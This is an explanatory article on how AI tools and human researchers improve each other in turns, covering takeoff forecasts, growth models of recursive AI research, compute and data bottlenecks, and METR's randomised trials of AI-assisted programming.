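# Alternating human augmentation and machine building as a path to AI takeoff

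## How researchers and AI tools improve each other in turns

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models to help build the next ones. In this cycle, called the alternating loop, a model writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers, who become more productive and build a better model to use as their next tool. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, describes AI systems as already increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026).

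A better AI model may well help people design the next one, whereas most tools, such as word processors, do little to speed up the invention of their successors. If this help is large enough, progress accelerates even while people remain part of the process. Writers on the subject use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and *intelligence explosion* for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

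Opinion on how fast a takeoff would be splits roughly into two camps. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the "faster" camp expects steady progress and then an explosion lasting three to twelve months, while the "slower" camp expects a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. Hardly anyone still expects a takeoff to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time whether humans or AIs direct them.

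### One round of the loop

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts using enormous amounts of data. Training takes computing power, or *compute*. A company also needs compute to run smaller experiments beforehand and to operate the finished models, including those that assist its own staff. All these uses draw on the same stock of chips.

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest public description of a round. It divides the human work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

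A round begins when the company finishes a model and gives it to its staff, which can happen before the public has access. Anthropic's employees, for example, worked with Claude Mythos Preview before its release.

The staff then give the model work. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would have been expected to take two to three days. Experiments work much the same way once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model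 rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

Next, people choose what to keep, because Claude can produce far more code and experimental results than a company can use. They have to decide which experiments deserve scarce compute, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. This skill is called *research taste*, and Anthropic thinks people are better at it than AI for now.

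The ideas that survive are used to train a new model. Some simply use more compute, while others are better methods that get more out of the same chips. Researchers account for these better methods with *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a company that adopts it triples its effective compute without adding chips. Running a model also comes to require less computation. The number of AI models that a fixed set of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years, according to 80,000 Hours.

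Finally, the new model replaces the old tool, and the staff give it bigger jobs. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. At the same success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Researchers could therefore go from delegating a snippet of code in 2024 to delegating a day's work in 2026 and checking it afterward.

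In practice, the rounds overlap and involve many tools besides the flagship model. Eric Drexler's newsletter essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* calls this "human-mediated feedback" and includes an example from years before chatbots. Practitioners of deep learning, the method behind today's models, once had to derive by hand the equations for adjusting each new kind of network. Software such as Theano automated the mathematics, which let many more people build networks, and some of what they built sped up later research. Drexler expects no single tool to matter very much, because he thinks relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while relaxing all of them would be revolutionary.

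### The far end of the scale

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI designs and builds its own successor without people doing essential work. Anthropic uses the term this way and adds that "we are not there yet". In the alternating loop, people still do essential work, even if it has shrunk to setting goals and judging results.

People outside the specialist literature use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, which causes confusion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. The loose usage covers both a company whose researchers use AI every day and a company that needs no researchers, which the strict definition treats as very different situations.

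Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* places AI research on a scale from unaided human work to full recursive self-improvement, according to how much of the next model AI builds and how much people build. The company's index borrows its levels from the research group Epoch AI, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) describes them in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. At AL0, AI plays no part. The levels rise through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 it needs no human involvement. In August 2026, Anthropic found that Claude was leading about a quarter of the work it measured and that none of that work had reached AL5.

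A lot could happen as AI development moves up this scale, well before it reaches the top. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a 2026 response by the evaluation group METR to one of Anthropic's risk reports, objects that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If METR is right, people who watch only for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense could miss this earlier acceleration.

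### Engelbart, Good and Vinge

The idea that people and tools can improve each other predates useful AI. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed a programme to raise human problem-solving ability with computers and accompanying new languages, methods and training. His strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the increased ability to pursue the next ones.

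Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, and gave nine reasons. Several would fit an AI company's plans today. For example, programs have an unambiguous form that a computer can work on, and it is easy to test whether they work. The ninth was that an augmentation laboratory needs programming itself, so better programming tools would speed up the laboratory. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Groups of four to six people would develop tools for their own programming, and would aim to get good at whatever kind of programming their research required. They were to build quick, rough improvements first, to help with the harder ones. At a later stage, one group would make tools solely for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while a second group turned the results into systems for the outside world.

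Engelbart's approach had nearly every part of the alternating loop, but it lacked a tool that could do much of the thinking. His computers stored, displayed and rearranged what people thought, and the ideas for the next tool came from people.

Three years later, the statistician I. J. Good described the opposite end of the scale in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument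 is hard to fault given its starting point, a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, but it leaves out the years in which machines are better than people at only some of them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected human augmentation with AI in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described "intelligence amplification" as another route to superhuman intelligence, and probably a much easier one, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He proposed teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and software that both gives its user guidance and receives it. He also expected work on AI to find applications in intelligence amplification, and vice versa. That expectation has held up better than his view that amplification would be easier than AI, because the most powerful amplifier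 researchers now have is AI.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence connected this idea to modern systems when OpenAI's GPT-4 was current. It called the usual picture, in which humans do all the research until a superintelligence arrives and does all of it, "too all-or-nothing." In its alternative, researchers delegate a small share of their work to the current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. They delegate more to that generation, get a bigger boost, and so on, until perhaps nothing remains to delegate. On this view, Good's end state may still arrive, but much of the acceleration could come before it.

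Vinge's list of routes also included biological improvement of the human intellect. In principle, this could also drive an alternating loop, with smarter researchers finding better ways to make researchers smarter, but each round would take far longer than with AI tools. A company can switch its whole staff to a new model in a day and have another one within months. A drug or an implant would have to go through years of trials, and Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. A genetic change before birth would help only once the child had grown up and trained as a scientist, so a single round would take about 25 years.

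### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast progress

AI tools have helped researchers most visibly with programming, which is only part of their job. Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week, spending twenty on code and twenty on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments, interpreting results, and talking to colleagues. If a new tool makes the coding instantaneous, the researcher can do the same work in twenty hours and so double their weekly output. Further improvements in coding tools can't raise output any more, because there is no coding time left to save.

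This is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about programs in which only some parts run faster. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and coding eight times faster, $S$ is about 1.8. Infinitely fast coding would raise it only to 2, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the limit would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100. Sceptics can therefore cite the law to explain why impressive tools have modest effects, and people who expect an explosion can cite it to explain why the effects might grow suddenly as the last slow tasks are automated. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff came up with more ideas and projects than the company could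 pursue.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they can adapt, for instance by coding five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa (2026), an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, examines how much difference this makes. It starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and supposes that coding used to take half their time. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, code output could at most have doubled. Eightfold growth therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work, or that people are writing a lot of code with little value.

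To put a number on the more hopeful reading, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Here $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ the quantity of all other work, and $\beta$ the share of time that went to coding before AI:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and no AI help outside coding, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the research output. That is above Amdahl's ceiling of 2 but well below 8. The estimate may still be too high. Kwa grants that AI code can be wordier than human code for the same function, that some of it is barely useful, and that people may write more of it because it has become fun.

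The example involves three quantities that people often confuse. *Coding uplift* is how many times faster programming work gets done with AI than without it. *Researcher uplift* is how many times more a researcher produces overall with AI, including non-coding work. *Progress speedup* is how many times faster AI improves because of AI help, given limits such as compute. Progress speedup is usually the smallest of the three, since better-equipped researchers still have to wait for chips. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a coding uplift of 8 gives a researcher uplift of 2.8 and a progress speedup of just under 1.8. Doubling the pace of progress would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, which in the same model requires a coding uplift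 of roughly 12.

People report all three as "AI makes us so many times faster", and comparing them directly suggests disagreements that may not exist. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift there is above 2, but Kwa thinks the most likely explanation for the difference is that the two numbers measure different things.

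Code output also differs from coding uplift, because people change how they spend their time. In a more general version of Kwa's model, the same eightfold output could come from engineers who code 23 times faster but now spend only 17% of their time on it, or from engineers who code about four times faster and do almost nothing else. Researcher uplift comes out near 3 either way, which is why Kwa prefers to start from code output. Output is also different from time saved. In a study of engineers' work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Epoch AI treats the human time needed to reproduce that work as an upper bound on the saving, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something else. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

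Progress speedup is the relevant measure for the alternating loop because it determines how much sooner the next model arrives. Whether the speedup grows from one round to the next depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how long each round takes.

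## Growth models: when the loop speeds up and when it fades

Every economy uses the knowledge it has to produce more, so economists had equations for this kind of feedback long before AI companies needed them. Most recent models of AI progress adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995. With a term added for compute, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, L^{\lambda}\, C^{\zeta}\, A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so $A$ doubles when a new method gets the same performance from half the compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which $A$ improves. On the right, $L$ is research labour, $C$ is the compute available for research, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

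If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them adds only about 41%, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent $\zeta$ plays the same role for compute. The last exponent, $\beta$, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find (it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ for coding time in Kwa's formula). Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate of software:

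$$g = \delta\, L^{\lambda}\, C^{\zeta}\, A^{-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same staff and chips can sustain. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. If they stopped adding staff and chips, software would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

### A fully automated loop

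Suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that the company's stock of chips stays the same. Labour then depends on software. If a new method halves the compute it takes to run an AI researcher, the company can run twice as many of them, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Putting this into the growth rate, and collecting everything constant into $c$, gives

$$g = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

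Improving software now supplies more researchers, which speeds up progress with strength $\lambda$, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which slows progress with strength $\beta$. The *returns to research effort* are the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$.

If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling of $A$ takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fades, even with no people in it to slow it down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's intelligence explosion might not happen for this reason.

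Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as it does today.

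The example leaves out any initial jump when AI replaces the human workforce, and that jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models.

However, the timing depends on more than $r$. In Jones's model, $\lambda$ is at most 1 because colleagues get in each other's way, and 1.40 is well above that. Halving both exponents leaves $r$ unchanged, but the tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

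### Estimates of r

We can measure $r$ from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, $r$ is 1.5.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) did this for three areas of AI, counting the authors who published in each area as its workforce. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares them with estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs. It also adds a new estimate based on the cost of running language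 models.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the first of these ranges lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for the remaining area is wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a firmer conclusion, that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It uses a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency, roughly midway between estimates of eight months for training and four months for running models.

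All these figures come from a period when companies were also buying far more compute, which probably makes $r$ look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. Some methods help only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Methods that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6. If a company with fixed compute could make only the improvements that don't depend on scale, $r$ would be around 0.1 and the loop would fade almost at once.

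That is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods for large runs because their companies were planning large runs. With fixed compute, they would have had reason to look for other methods. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates omit improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. A more capable AI may also be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones. Both effects would raise $r$. A central guess slightly above 1 seems reasonable, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the true value is above or below 1.

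### Loops with people still in them

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, models the alternating loop with only eight parameters. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, a detailed forecast with 33 parameters.

METR supposes that AI has automated a share $f$ of research tasks and does them so fast that they never delay other work. People move to the remaining $1-f$, so each of those tasks gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much human effort as before. This is Amdahl's law with the automated tasks taking no time.

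Progress rises by less than effort, because labour is only one input. METR's assumptions put the labour exponent $\lambda$ between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into progress speedup, sets it at 0.55. With compute fixed, the pace of progress is multiplied by $(1/(1-f))^{\lambda}$:

| Share automated | Human effort per remaining task | Pace if *λ* = 0.1 | Pace if *λ* = 0.35 | Pace if *λ* = 0.55 |
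|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3.5× |
| 99% | 100× | 1.6× | 5.0× | 12.6× |

Automating 99% of research would therefore make software progress between 1.6 and more than 12 times as fast, depending on the assumed contribution of labour. The gains also come late, since going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies the pace by as much as going from zero to 90%.

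METR's median forecast is that automation of AI research and development will reach 99% in 2032. In most of its simulations, AI software is at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035 and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher. These figures are far above those in the table because staff and compute also grow. METR assumes that the workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. It also assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and AI had automated between a quarter and half of the work. METR describes these inputs as educated guesses.

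Some assumptions are deliberately cautious, namely that AI never automates everything, that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and that AI with superhuman research taste brings no separate gain. The date depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

METR models the second of these with an S-shaped curve. Once AI does most of the work, the multiplier $1/(1-f)$ grows roughly as $A^{v}$, where $v$ is the speed of automation. With staff and chips fixed, progress then accelerates only if $\lambda v$ is greater than $\beta$, a condition much like the one for full automation. In METR's ranges, $v$ is at most 0.67 and $\lambda$ at most 0.35, so their product is at most about 0.23, while $\beta$ is at least 0.3. The loop therefore always fades in this model without added chips or staff. The model produces enormous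 gains by 2035 because companies keep adding both, and in the average run the chips contribute more.

Tadepalli also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, yet finds that progress could accelerate with staff and chips fixed. For that to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding up everything else. The computing power needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough. Otherwise, a company that automates more tasks only divides the same total amount of AI labour among them. Each condition has its own version of $r$, and both must be above 1.

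Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper. When the simulations include the uncertainty in each input, both conditions hold in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In 80% of simulations, the cost of running AI is the tighter constraint.

The estimate for taking over tasks looks optimistic. It combines METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with the lengths of 96 test tasks. The result is that each doubling in the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That would follow if research tasks were similar in length to the test tasks and if length alone made them hard to automate. But deciding which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be one of the last tasks a company hands over to AI.

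Tadepalli also assumes that AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human effort on others. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when no amount of one input can replace another. METR's model sets it to zero, so automating 90% of tasks can multiply output by at most ten, before labour's exponent reduces the gain further. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a figure from a model of the wider economy, which raises the ceiling to about 370. Using zero instead lowers the estimate for taking over tasks from 3.45 to roughly 1.35, still above 1. Most of the remaining disagreement is about experiments. METR attributes 65% to 88% of the returns to compute, while Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments.

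### How long each round takes

When $r$ is above 1, the equation for full automation implies that software quality would become infinite in a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only about 19 months in total. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or *vertical asymptote*, at that time.

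Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The model would stop matching reality before then. But Ord also finds that the equation has a problem well before that point, because it assumes each improvement feeds back into research instantly. A better training method doesn't help researchers until someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. The time this takes is the *generation time*.

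Suppose that the $n$-th round takes time $T_n$ and improves AI by some amount. To reach a vertical asymptote, the company has to complete infinitely many rounds before a fixed date. This is possible only if the generation times add up to a finite total:

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots < \infty$$

If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the previous one, all the rounds together take twelve months, and an asymptote is possible. If the rounds take six months, then three, then two, then one and a half (six divided by the number of the round), they still shrink towards zero, but so slowly that the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. There is also no asymptote if rounds have a minimum length, such as a day, no matter how large each improvement is. When the times shrink fast enough, even small improvements are enough for an asymptote, provided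 that they add up without limit.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If each round takes a fixed time and squares the quality of a company's software instead of doubling it, quality would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four rounds. In the usual equations, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in an asymptote, but Ord argues that it normally doesn't once the rounds have a duration.

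A loop that waits for training runs and human decisions can't complete a round faster than those steps allow. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a hypothetical company's round lasts six months: two for research, one for people to decide what to train and whether to deploy it, and three for training. If AI cuts the research to almost nothing, the round still takes four months, so the company completes three rounds a year instead of two. If each round doubles the quality of its software, yearly growth rises from fourfold to eightfold and stays there. The month of human decisions grows from a sixth of the round to a quarter, so it matters more as the other steps get faster.

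Companies can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training run, or by using better methods to train an equally good model sooner. Forethought thinks such workarounds could let progress keep accelerating. Each has limits, though. If a company uses an efficiency gain to finish training early, it can't also use that gain to train a more capable model. Quick loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, take seconds but change only a small part of the system. Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the model itself changes.

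In the scenario Ord considers most plausible, AI progress starts at today's exponential rate, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, and settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter. It eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit. During the faster phase, a constant tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress into every year.

### Obstacles outside the basic equation

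Chan and colleagues group the frictions that could stop an explosion into diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. They judge that the evidence on diminishing returns mildly favours an explosion and that the evidence on compute is mixed. There is almost no direct evidence on time-consuming processes.

#### Compute for experiments

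Millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. The research equation, however, multiplies labour by compute, so enough extra labour can compensate for any shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether this is realistic, using data they collected on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

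The method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy a lot more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the mix responds to the change in relative prices. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much labour is available.

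Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted compute in the ordinary way. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all. The results differ because chip time became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

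If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, $r > 1$. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. They already extrapolate from small runs to much larger ones, and AI might help them do it better, but some ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

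The data are too limited to show which of these results is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot over the years, their estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong.

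#### Data and work that must happen in order

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research is less exposed to this shortage than most fields, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and learn from the result. An AI learning biology may need to wait for laboratory experiments.

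Another limit is how much research can happen at once. In the research equation, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by the same factor whether it starts with a hundred researchers or a hundred million, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) instead caps the benefit of adding researchers. Epoch AI explains that in the conventional model, one can infer from past growth whether the loop will explode, but that this cap adds another parameter.

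A project with a hundred steps, each of which depends on the result of the last, takes a hundred days if each step takes a day. Hiring another million researchers won't shorten it, but using researchers who think ten times faster will. An estimate of $r$ above 1 would then be a poor guide to the later stages of an explosion, because the data behind it come from workforces that grew from hundreds to thousands of people, not from thousands to millions. At that stage, software that makes each AI faster would help more than software that lets a company run more of them.

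#### Links to chips and the economy

The analysis so far has held the number of chips fixed, which makes the loop look weaker than it would be over several years. Better AI can help design chips, and companies that earn more from AI can buy more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these links between fields of research and the rest of the economy. They find that growth becomes explosive when the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no loop could do so alone.

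Suppose that making software 1% better speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, and that making chips 1% better speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Growth in either field alone would fade, since a 1% improvement raises the field's speed by less than 1%. But when both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

In their simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors produce a vertical asymptote within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Ord's objection is especially strong here because new chips require factories that take years to build. The links make compute less likely to stop the loop permanently, but they can't ease the compute constraint much within months.

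### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the theory to ask whether AI progress in today's loop would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires better software to raise AI capability enough, and capability to raise research effort enough, to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

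They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling training compute has historically added about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling software efficiency does the same. They also assume the return to research is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A loop on the borderline between speeding up and fading must then double its research effort with every 4.5 points, or increase it by about 15% per point.

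The current figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI clearly helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey very likely overstates the gain. Research effort also includes compute, so it should have risen by less than the engineers' productivity.

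The comparison is more fragile than those percentages suggest. If the return to research is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, rather than 1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, which the generous figure of 9% already exceeds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI probably became more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The loop was more likely than not still below the threshold when Cunningham and colleagues made the calculation, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty.

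Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that acceleration lasts. AI may be much better at some improvements than at others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would at most double, and the spurt would end unless AI learned to improve the other process. During the spurt, a company's measurements could look much like the start of an explosion. Ord similarly argues from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about how returns will change later, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will explode.

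## Controlled experiments with programmers and with AI working alone

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation relied on engineers' impression that Claude had made them four times as productive. Researchers can check such impressions with experiments that randomly assign which tasks a programmer does with AI. The tasks done with and without AI should then be about equally difficult, so a consistent difference in how long they take should come from the AI.

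### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers picked jobs from their own to-do lists, split them into tasks of an hour or two, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, METR then chose at random whether the developer could use AI.

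According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, and afterward they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the tools and the ways people use them have changed. Even at the time, it applied to a narrow group. The developers knew their own mature projects thoroughly, so they probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

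One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, also described keeping some work out of the trial. Submitting an important or daunting task meant risking having to do it without AI. Large open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more, were hard to write up as tasks. The participant added that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

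The developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to look for other evidence when people report large gains from AI. Each had done about fifteen tasks, some with AI and some without, and as a group they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Why METR could not simply repeat it

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. In it, 57 developers, including ten from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

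| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. METR's phrase, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both later intervals include zero, so these results don't rule out that AI made no difference.

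Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

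Leaving out a single task like that can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task that AI cuts from twenty hours to two. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial shows a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI saves about half the time, cutting the total from 38 hours to about 19. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

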